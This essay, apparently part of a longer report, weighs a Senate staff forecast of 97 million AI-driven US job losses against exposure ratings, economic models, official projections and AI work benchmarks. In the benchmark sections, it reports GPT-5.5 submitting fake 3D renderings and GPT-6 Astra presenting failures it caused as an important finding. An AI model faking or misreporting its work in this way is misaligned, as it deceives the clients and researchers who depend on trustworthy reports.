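New ratings were needed for language models, and the most influential came from a team that included OpenAI researchers. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET. The paper counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. Its main measure gave full weight to tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up this much, and half weight to tasks that would also need extra software, such as a program that searches a company's records.

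"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and about 19% had at least half. Both figures come from the same ratings, so a headline could use either.

Exposure in this sense means that software could save time on a task. If a nurse can write a discharge summary in ten minutes instead of 20, the task is exposed, even though the nurse still writes it. Eloundou and colleagues didn't predict when employers would adopt the software, or whether it would replace workers or help them. The Senate staff adapted this approach to predict job losses.

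In a presentation to the National Academies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that its analysts combined the same scores with other research to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. They used the scores to choose which occupations to examine, not to estimate how many jobs would be lost.

### Counting what people ask chatbots to do

Researchers no longer have to rely on opinions to estimate jobs' exposure to AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* lists the usual sources as expert estimates, AI models' own assessments, résumés and job descriptions, and records of how people use chatbots. The chatbot records at least cover work that somebody has tried to do with AI.

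Microsoft's researchers based the Copilot scores on 200,000 anonymized US conversations from 2024, which they matched to the work activities in O*NET. An occupation scores highly if people often use Copilot for its activities, succeed at them and cover a large part of each one. Anthropic's Economic Index similarly analyzes conversations with Claude, and separates those in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it.

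Chatbot conversations can overstate AI's reach into a job, though, because someone who asks Copilot about a rash or a contract may not be a nurse or a lawyer. The results can be strange. People who work as models score 0.35, the same as management analysts. The investment firm Apollo (2026), however, argues that Claude's records probably understate AI's reach, because they capture narrow activities such as editing and programming better than the broader purposes workers associate with their jobs.

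The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine both kinds of evidence, on 27 August 2026, ten months after the staff report. According to TechInformed, the categories draw on five outside sources. Three estimate theoretical exposure by comparing AI's abilities with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires, and two measure observed exposure using data from Claude and Copilot. The BLS sorted occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure, with 206 occupations in the top group.

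The categories are relative, so "very high" means higher than most other occupations and doesn't measure what share of the work AI could do. The agency expects employment to fall for customer service representatives and grow for web developers, though both are in that group. It warns users not to read the categories as forecasts of employment or worker replacement. The categories also don't distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping people do it.

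In *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, Nordqvist (2026) highlights the agency's further caution that the underlying measures treat each task as independent of the others. A plumbing firm that automates its quotes, for example, still needs a plumber to reach the pipe. The staff's formula makes the same simplification.

### The Tufts estimate

Unlike the BLS, *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a report from Tufts University's Digital Planet, estimates how many jobs AI could eliminate. It puts the figure at 9.3 million US jobs in the next two to five years, about 6% of the 151 million it covers. The figure could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 19.5 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI.

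Digital Planet, a research program at Tufts, combined exposure ratings with the Claude and Copilot records and with scenarios for adoption. It gives a range of job losses and makes some allowance for employers' behavior, while the staff report does neither. Both estimates are gross figures. Digital Planet's industry table labels the losses "net", but the researchers deliberately left out new jobs.

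They also found that the jobs AI can help with tend to be the jobs it will eliminate, and concluded that "AI's productivity promise is a displacement pipeline." That could happen if one analyst using AI does the work of two. But their estimate uses no employer payroll data, and it draws both the help and the expected losses partly from the same Claude records, so some of the link may come from their method.

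The two totals cover different periods and technologies, so any comparison is rough. If the Tufts losses continued at a steady pace for ten years, the central estimate would be 19 million to 47 million jobs, depending on whether the first 9.3 million took five years or two. The losses would reach the staff's 97 million only if they hit the top of the Tufts range in two years and kept up that pace for a full ten years.

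### How the rankings compare

The staff report ranks occupations differently from the newer ratings and also gives a different job total. The table compares its results for four of its best-known occupations with the Oxford experts' 2013 answers and recent ratings of AI exposure.

| Occupation | Staff report: share of jobs lost | Oxford experts, 2013 | Recent exposure ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | 89% | Fast-food cooks automatable | 745th of 757 occupations (Digital Planet) |
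| Accountants and auditors | 64% | Automatable | Highest of the three that Apollo charts |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | Not asked; delivery drivers automatable | Lowest of the three that Apollo charts |
| Registered nurses | 40% | Not automatable | Between truck drivers and accountants (Apollo) |

Accountants are the only one of the four occupations that everyone rates as highly exposed. Apollo's chart, which combines several studies, seems to place nurses slightly above truck drivers, the reverse of the staff's order, and accountants well above both. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) describes a separate rating of 2,087 work activities. Caregiving and physical work rated low, which again suggests limited exposure for much of what nurses do.

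The disagreement over fast food is extreme. Digital Planet expects about 84,000 job losses in all of accommodation and food services, roughly a fortieth of what the staff predicted for fast-food and counter workers alone. Researchers tend to agree most about the jobs rated least exposed. Nordqvist reports that the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven exposure measures, which differed more for highly exposed jobs and showed strong agreement that plumbers had minimal exposure.

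Most of the gap comes from the newer ratings' narrower focus on language models, which can't do physical work such as frying food. The staff's ranking of jobs is much more like the 2013 ranking, for which the Oxford experts also considered robots. GPT-4.1 may have learned that older view in training.

The resemblance is a problem for the staff because the 2013 ratings were least consistent on physical work. Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their model gave higher risks to occupations that needed more of it. Coelli and Borland found that employment from 2013 to 2018 grew more slowly in jobs that required the least handling of objects than in jobs that required a moderate amount. The evidence wasn't conclusive, but it suggested that dexterity protects jobs, as Frey and Osborne had originally argued.

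Robots may yet overcome the obstacle. Nordqvist cites a 2025 contest in simulated homes in which the best team's system completed 12.4% of long household tasks. On a set of short, well-defined tasks, the leading system succeeded 89.4% of the time. The staff's figures for fast food and freight handling assume that robots will close most of that gap within ten years and that restaurants and warehouses will then buy them.

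## Economic models and official projections

Even if GPT-4.1 had rated every task correctly, its ratings would only have measured how much work machines could do. The staff seem to have converted that share of the work directly into a share of jobs lost. Economists who model automation don't make that conversion, and their estimates for the next decade are much lower.

### From an automated task to a lost job

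In a June 2026 interview for Goldman Sachs's podcast, Neil Thompson, who runs a research lab at MIT, listed what has to happen before a capable AI changes anyone's job. The AI must be able to do the task when it has all the relevant information, and somebody then has to get it that information. Software could check patients in at a doctor's office, but it would need access to private records to give them medical advice. The finished system also has to be worth its cost, and Thompson's lab has found that in many cases it might not be. Large businesses will complete these steps before small ones, and some tasks may never be automated. Thompson said businesses have automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that computers looked able to take over in the 1980s.

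If an employer does get through them all, each burger or tax return takes less labor. The number of jobs also depends on how many more burgers and tax returns people buy once they get cheaper.

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 translators. AI takes over 40% of their working time at no cost, and the price of a translated page falls by 40%. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond to the price change. If *e* is 0, they buy the same number of pages at any price. If *e* is 1, their total spending stays the same, so they buy 67% more pages.

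$$\text{jobs} = 1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.6^{-e} = 1{,}000 \times 0.6^{\,1-e}$$

The first 0.6 is the labor that each page still needs, and 0.6 to the power −*e* is the growth in pages.

| *e* | Pages sold, compared with before | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 600 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 times | 775 |
| 1 | 1.67 times | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 times | 1,291 |

The same automation eliminates 400 jobs in the first row and adds 291 in the last. The staff's formula applies the first row's result to every occupation. That may be about right for payroll clerks, because a company has to run payroll every two weeks however cheap it becomes. It's less likely to be right for translators, since a manufacturer might pay to translate manuals it used to leave untranslated if translation were cheaper. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) reports that where AI helps workers rather than replacing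 them, lower costs can raise demand enough to increase employment.

Some of the example's assumptions understate the job losses. It treats translators' pay as the industry's only cost. If pay were half the cost, the price would fall by only 20%, and with an *e* of 1 the industry would keep 750 translators instead of 1,000. Keeping them all would require an *e* of about 2.3. The result is the same if pay is the only cost but the AI costs half as much as the labor it saves. If the AI costs almost as much as that labor, the price hardly falls and about 600 jobs remain, regardless of how strongly customers would respond to a lower price.

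The example also assumes that competition forces firms to pass on the savings. If firms keep the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall and 400 translators lose their jobs at any value of *e*. This is close to the future the staff described, but ITIF expects competition to prevent it.

Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Employers can't always divide the remaining work among fewer people. Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. If it rose 2% a year for ten years because the population was aging, the 600 jobs in the first row would become about 730. Translators may also keep more of the jobs by accepting lower wages, in which case some of the damage shows up in their pay instead of in the unemployment figures.

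Thompson also thinks it's a mistake to assume that automating 30% of a job cuts demand for the worker by 30%, because the effect depends on which 30% it is. Satellite navigation took over the most skilled part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least skilled part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay. Predicting either outcome would have required some idea of which tasks were hard to learn, as well as which were automated.

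### What happens when machines outrun new work

The translator example leaves out work that doesn't exist yet, which *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) puts at the center of its model. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Restrepo, an economist at Boston University, also wrote the research on automation and wages that the staff cited.

Their model arranges an industry's tasks from easiest to hardest for machines, along a line of length one that runs from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do everything up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, people's share of the industry's income is *N* − *I*. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.3, they get 70%. Automation that moves *I* up to 0.4 cuts their share to 60%, which the paper calls the displacement effect. The reinstatement effect occurs when someone invents new tasks that only people can do. If these raise *N* to 1.1,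 the oldest tasks drop out and people's share returns to 70%.

Automation also makes the industry more productive, which raises demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. If workers' share of output falls from 70% to 60%, output has to grow by a sixth to keep their total pay the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated phone lines, which replace people but save little money. In the translator example, this would be an AI that costs almost as much as the labor it saves.

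They estimated these effects for the US economy from the share of each industry's income that went to workers. The figures below are average yearly effects on labor demand, which they measured as total pay divided by population.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement by automation | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

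New tasks roughly offset automation for four decades but then fell behind, according to a follow-up study by the same economists. The staff cited it through the MIT News article *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. Within industries that adopted automation, displacement came to 17% of jobs from 1947 to 1987 and new opportunities to 19%. From 1987 to 2016, displacement was 16% and new opportunities were 10%. The staff's summary, that displacement had outstripped new job creation, is fair.

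It supports less than they needed, though. Total pay per head still grew after 1987, because productivity growth outweighed the net loss of tasks, and US payrolls grew by more than 40 million jobs over those three decades. The pace was also far slower than anything in the staff's forecast. Replacing 58% of jobs in ten years means losing about 8% of the remainder every year, roughly 12 times the 0.7% that Acemoglu and Restrepo found. (The comparison is loose, since one figure is about jobs and the other about pay.)

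Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed competitive markets and attributed to automation any fall in workers' share of income that wages and machine prices couldn't explain. If employers gained the power to pay less, as the staff believe they did, the method would count some of that effect as automation. This weakness matters particularly for the staff's report because some of the same evidence could support either of its two explanations for stagnant pay.

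Acemoglu expects far fewer than 97 million lost jobs. He told Goldman Sachs in June 2026 that he expected net losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. He expects larger losses over ten to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them. He is most uncertain about robotics, because physical tasks make up about half the work in the US economy. The staff's prediction depends heavily on those tasks being automated.

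### Whether there is a fixed amount of work

ITIF accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so a job taken by a machine is lost permanently. It replied that whoever gets the savings from a machine spends them on something else, such as a personal trainer.

ITIF also conceded that, by its own analysis, technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. Joblessness mostly didn't rise, it said, because the savings from technology paid for more of the work people were already doing, such as teaching, nursing and selling insurance. ITIF therefore agrees with the staff that machines directly destroy more jobs than they create, but disagrees about what happens to the savings.

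The staff of the Senate HELP Committee answered that artificial labor could take the other jobs too. Whether this argument holds depends on who gets paid for the machines. Suppose the translators' customers spend their savings in restaurants where robots do 40% of the work. If the robots cost almost nothing and restaurants compete, meals get cheaper and the customers have money left for other things. As long as people do some of the work in whatever the customers buy, most of the money ends up as wages. But if the robots' owner charges nearly as much as a cook earns, up to 40% of the restaurants' wage bill goes to the owner. That money creates jobs only if the owner spends it on things that people make.

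The staff's argument about new jobs therefore depends on their argument about corporate power. If a few companies can keep the price of artificial labor high, respending will create far fewer jobs than ITIF expects. If those companies have to compete, the lump-of-labor objection mostly holds, unless machines become able to provide nearly everything people want to buy.

The Senate staff report estimates that machines would replace about 58% of today's jobs. If new jobs resembled today's, people would still get around two in five of them. The report does not predict that machines would take all new jobs.

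The historical evidence is inconclusive. Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that "no general law of economics" makes job creation match job destruction. Job creation outpaced destruction in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly lagged behind it since the late 1970s. The economy has avoided mass unemployment in that time, but the employment rate of men without a college degree has dropped considerably and their pay has stagnated.

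### The comparison with ordinary turnover

Rinehart compared the prediction with normal job turnover. Americans leave or lose 4 million to 6 million jobs in a typical month, or 480 million to 720 million over a decade. The 100 million jobs in the staff report would be at most about a fifth of that total.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because most of those jobs still exist after the workers leave. When a waiter quits and the restaurant hires a replacement the next week, the statistics record a separation, but the restaurant has as many waiters as before. The Senate staff predicted the loss of 1.2 million waiting jobs, meaning that restaurants would no longer need those waiters. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported 5.4 million hires in September 2026 and only 1.6 million layoffs. Most people who leave a job weren't laid off,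 and employers hire roughly as many people as leave.

Job creation and destruction make a better comparison than total turnover. Joseph Briggs, who leads Goldman's global economics team, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. He expects AI to displace 15 million workers over a decade, and calculated that employers could absorb them all by creating jobs 5% faster, or 1.5 million more a year. By the same calculation, absorbing the staff's 97 million would require 9.7 million more jobs a year, a 32% increase, for ten years. Some of the 97 million jobs would disappear anyway, so the true requirement would be lower. Even so, a loss that looks modest beside total turnover would greatly increase the number of jobs destroyed.

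### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its latest ten-year projections on 27 August 2026. It expects employment to grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million. This projection doesn't necessarily contradict the staff report's estimate that AI could eliminate 97 million jobs.

But the BLS total can't show mass unemployment, whatever AI does. The agency projects how many people will want to work in 2035, then assumes full employment, with only the few people between jobs out of work. If AI eliminated half of all office jobs, this method would still project jobs for nearly everyone, in other occupations. The projected growth of 3.5% is much slower than the previous decade's, but AI isn't the main reason. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* cites the aging population, and notes that other reports have also blamed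 a steep drop in immigration.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. Its economists explain that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, their projections would show higher output but the same employment. Their method could show the effect of AI raising productivity more in some industries than in others, but they have no data on which industries those would be and consider guessing too speculative. If technology advances much faster than before, they write, their methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

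The agency's analysts factor AI into the projections one occupation at a time, when they find convincing evidence. For example, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), the agency's account of the previous round, projects that employment of claims adjusters will fall by 5.1%, partly because software can now estimate repair costs from photographs. Employment of medical transcriptionists is projected to fall by 4.9%. Employment of interpreters and translators is still projected to grow by 1.7%, despite their very high Copilot score. Radiologist employment is also projected to grow, because demand for health care outweighs the time that AI saves them.

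These adjustments are small, and the two sets of projections conflict. The staff predicted that four office occupations (customer service representatives, general clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks) would lose a total of 7 million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the whole office and administrative group to lose 752,100. It also expects growth for registered nurses and in transportation and warehousing, where the staff predicted heavy losses. The agency's figures are net and the staff's are gross, but that difference explains little of the ninefold gap in clerical work unless offices create millions of new clerical jobs while automating the old ones.

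### Consultants, bankers and an AI executive

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), published by McKinsey's research arm in September 2026, estimated that AI and other automation could reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million US jobs over ten years. This is the best available comparison for the staff's 97 million, because both are gross figures that include machines as well as software. McKinsey's estimate is a little over a third as large.

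They expect growth to add more than 40 million jobs over the same period. Much of the change would happen within occupations, so about 11 million workers may have to move to a different one, or 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. Some of the expected growth comes from an aging population and from building infrastructure, which are fairly predictable. Some comes from jobs that they say nobody can imagine yet, and they base that part on history, as the BLS does.

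Workers could have trouble changing occupations even if there are enough jobs. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only one worker in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, while about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

Goldman Sachs bases its estimate on productivity instead of tasks. Its economists assume that AI will eventually make US workers 15% more productive, then use the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses to estimate how many workers will be displaced. In August 2025 they estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to 9% by October 2026, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The productivity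 assumption was still 15%, so the bank must have raised the number of job losses it expects for each gain in productivity.

In the earlier estimate, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong thought that AI could automate 25% of all work hours (Fortune, 2026) but expected it to displace only 6% to 7% of jobs, about a quarter as much. Applying that ratio to the staff's own ratings would have cut their estimate from 97 million jobs to about 25 million, though nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a shock that large.

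Briggs also thinks the timing will be uneven. He found that companies have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during each of the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If this pattern holds, a few years with little job loss would be weak evidence about the eventual total. The BLS doesn't try to anticipate recessions, so its method would miss the pattern. Goldman Sachs expected the displacement in its earlier estimate to add 0.6 percentage points to unemployment if the transition took ten years, and much more if most of it came early.

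The most alarming forecast the staff quoted came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He gave no model to support this forecast. In a US labor force of roughly 170 million people, that unemployment rate would put 17 million to 34 million out of work, well short of the staff's 97 million. The two forecasts also focus on different jobs. The staff's largest projected losses are in fast food, customer service, freight handling and retail, where most workers don't have white-collar jobs.

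Amodei has since made a more hopeful argument. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Under the translator formula, if 90% of the work is automated, all 1,000 translators keep their jobs only if *e* is at least 1, which means that customers buy at least ten times as many pages. If *e* is 0.5, about 316 translators keep their jobs.

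Amodei hasn't dropped the warning, however. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported in November 2026 that he thinks AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In September, Anthropic had outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, inferred from these that one in five white-collar jobs could be lost within four years. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had written in July that he saw no significant effect on the labor market so far, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That headline overstates the conflict, since Amodei was predicting the next few years and McCrory was describing the present.

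| Forecast | Period | Method | Result | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee minority staff, October 2025 | Ten years | GPT-4.1's task ratings, apparently converted directly into jobs | 97 million jobs lost | Gross |
| Ramírez and colleagues, September 2026 | Ten years | Model of automation and economic growth | 36 million job equivalents lost, over 40 million added | Both |
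| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | About ten years | Productivity gain and past job losses | Up to 9% of workers displaced (about 15 million) | Gross |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 | 2025–2035 | Labor force, full employment, past pace of technology | 5.9 million jobs added | Net |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Five years | Expert judgment | Less than 2% to 4% of jobs lost | Net |
| Amodei, May 2025 | One to five years | Executive's judgment | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost, unemployment of 10% to 20% | Job loss gross, unemployment net |

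### How far the past is a guide

The BLS, Goldman and McKinsey all rely on how earlier technologies affected work. The BLS defends this approach by pointing out that job losses from new technology have usually taken longer than technologists expected. The Oxford predictions of 2013 are a good example.

Forecasts of AI itself may instead have been too low, as the writer Benjamin Todd argued in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026).

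The BLS and Todd can both be right because they describe opposite ends of Thompson's chain. A model can go from failing a test to passing it in a year while a hospital is still negotiating access to its own records. Thompson told Goldman Sachs that adoption would take much longer than the growth of AI's abilities. Acemoglu sees a similar delay, saying that large employers don't yet have the reliable, easy-to-use applications they would need outside coding.

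Even if adoption is slow, though, technology may change faster than it has in the past, and the BLS has said that its method would fail if that happened. The 5.9 million is best read as an estimate of what would happen if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Goldman's 15 million and McKinsey's 36 million rely less on history, but if AI keeps beating forecasts, they are more likely to be too low than too high. The staff's total is still more than six times Goldman's estimate and nearly three times McKinsey's.

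## Office, customer service and fast-food jobs: tests of what AI can do

Tests of AI on actual work are a better check on GPT-4.1's task ratings than economic forecasts are, but only a partial one, because the ratings describe what machines will be able to do by about 2035. If AI can already do more of a job than its rating implied, the rating was too low, but a rating could still prove correct if AI can't do the work yet.

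The staff predicted that fast-food workers and customer service representatives would lose a larger share of their jobs than accountants and software developers. Since then, AI has advanced at these jobs in roughly the opposite order.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole projects that clients have paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), the index's 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 fields, from architecture and animation to data analysis and web applications, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

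An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Projects judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the model. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so most of the progress came in a single release.

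The earlier gains came from changes in the testing as well as better models. In the July round, the testers added a second agent that inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable result cost about $930, more than the average freelancer's fee. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would mean about $360 per acceptable result.

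A client would also need someone to determine which results were acceptable. The testers tried AI judges, but these overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry.

The index leaves out most of what happens in an ordinary job, such as answering a colleague's question or noticing that a regular customer hasn't paid. It also leans toward design and media, which few of the staff's 20 listed occupations involve. Still, the share of projects completed by the best agent rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is some of the strongest evidence in the staff's favor. They were predicting ten years of progress, and much of the skepticism about their report came when the share was still 2.5%.

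### Office tasks with the files attached

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the office occupations in the staff report more directly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into test tasks for 44 occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer service representatives. Other experts then compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. *GDPval* excludes fast-food workers because OpenAI chose jobs that people do mostly on a computer.

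In fall 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete only one project in 40. Both tests use professional work, but a GDPval task comes with the necessary files and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which may require an animated film or a building design in a format that only specialist software can open.

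OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Since then, many published scores have come from GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 had the top score when Anthropic released it in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a review by the data-labeling company Labellerr, put that score at 1932, compared with 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8.

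These are Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A lead of 42 points means judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time. The ratings compare models with each other, not with professionals, so nobody can calculate from them how much of an accountant's work a model could do.

GDPval's tasks also start after someone has decided what needs doing and gathered the material. An accountant may spend the morning finding out why a client's receipts don't match the bank statement, and then has to answer for the result if the tax authority objects. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, and in an office somebody has to supply that context. Their cost analysis assumed that a person would oversee the model.

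### How long a task AI can finish

The research group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

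$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one-half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

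*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

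The rate of growth is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples aren't equally difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

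The choice of tasks is a larger problem for the staff's predictions. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares them to work given to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the company, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's latest update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

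Half the time is also a low standard for an employer. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes five steps and AI gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody checks the work and the errors are independent, AI gets all five steps right only 33% of the time.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined that 80% standard inside AI companies by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer for the same models. His figures imply that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work was only about 12 minutes. Naam estimated the longer horizons from other test scores, so the gap isn't an error in METR's measurements. But if the OpenAI figure is even roughly right, a model can pass very long coding tests and still need frequent help with research work at the company that built it.

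### Trying to hand over an office's work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the same standards they use for people's work. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results if an employee had submitted them. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none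 met the standard for employees.

The staff's formula appears to count a "partially" automatable task as two-thirds of a task lost. The models Epoch tested met about two-thirds of the requirements, but people still had to check and fix the work on every task except a basic charting one, which Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow, so AI could improve for years with little effect on a job and then take over several of its tasks in quick succession.

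A research group's work involves more judgment than a payroll office's. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is closer to clerical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on it, up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher, at 53.9%.

The Senate HELP Committee staff also collected an estimate from JPMorgan Chase, which told investors in May 2025 that AI would help cut its operations staff by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Without that growth, the same productivity gain would cut the staff by about 28%. Over ten years at the same pace, the reduction would be 19% with growth and 48% without it. The committee staff predicted losses of 66% for general office clerks and 80% for secretaries, well above what even this bank, which was enthusiastic about AI, expected.

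### Customer service

Customer service has better field evidence than most office work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Teams got it at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who did not have it yet.

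Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best ones became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company could handle them in 13% fewer hours, far below the 83% job loss the staff predicted. But the assistant used a much older model than today's, and the company had designed it to help agents, so the study can't show how many agents a current model could replace.

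The Swedish payments company Klarna tried replacing workers with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, which it said was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much emphasis on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

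Klarna kept the assistant and said later in 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 agents, though critics of AI often describe the case as a failure. The assistant's two-thirds share of chats is the closest any of this evidence comes to the staff's 83%. That figure probably overstates its share of the work, since a question about a due date takes less time than a dispute over a fraudulent purchase.

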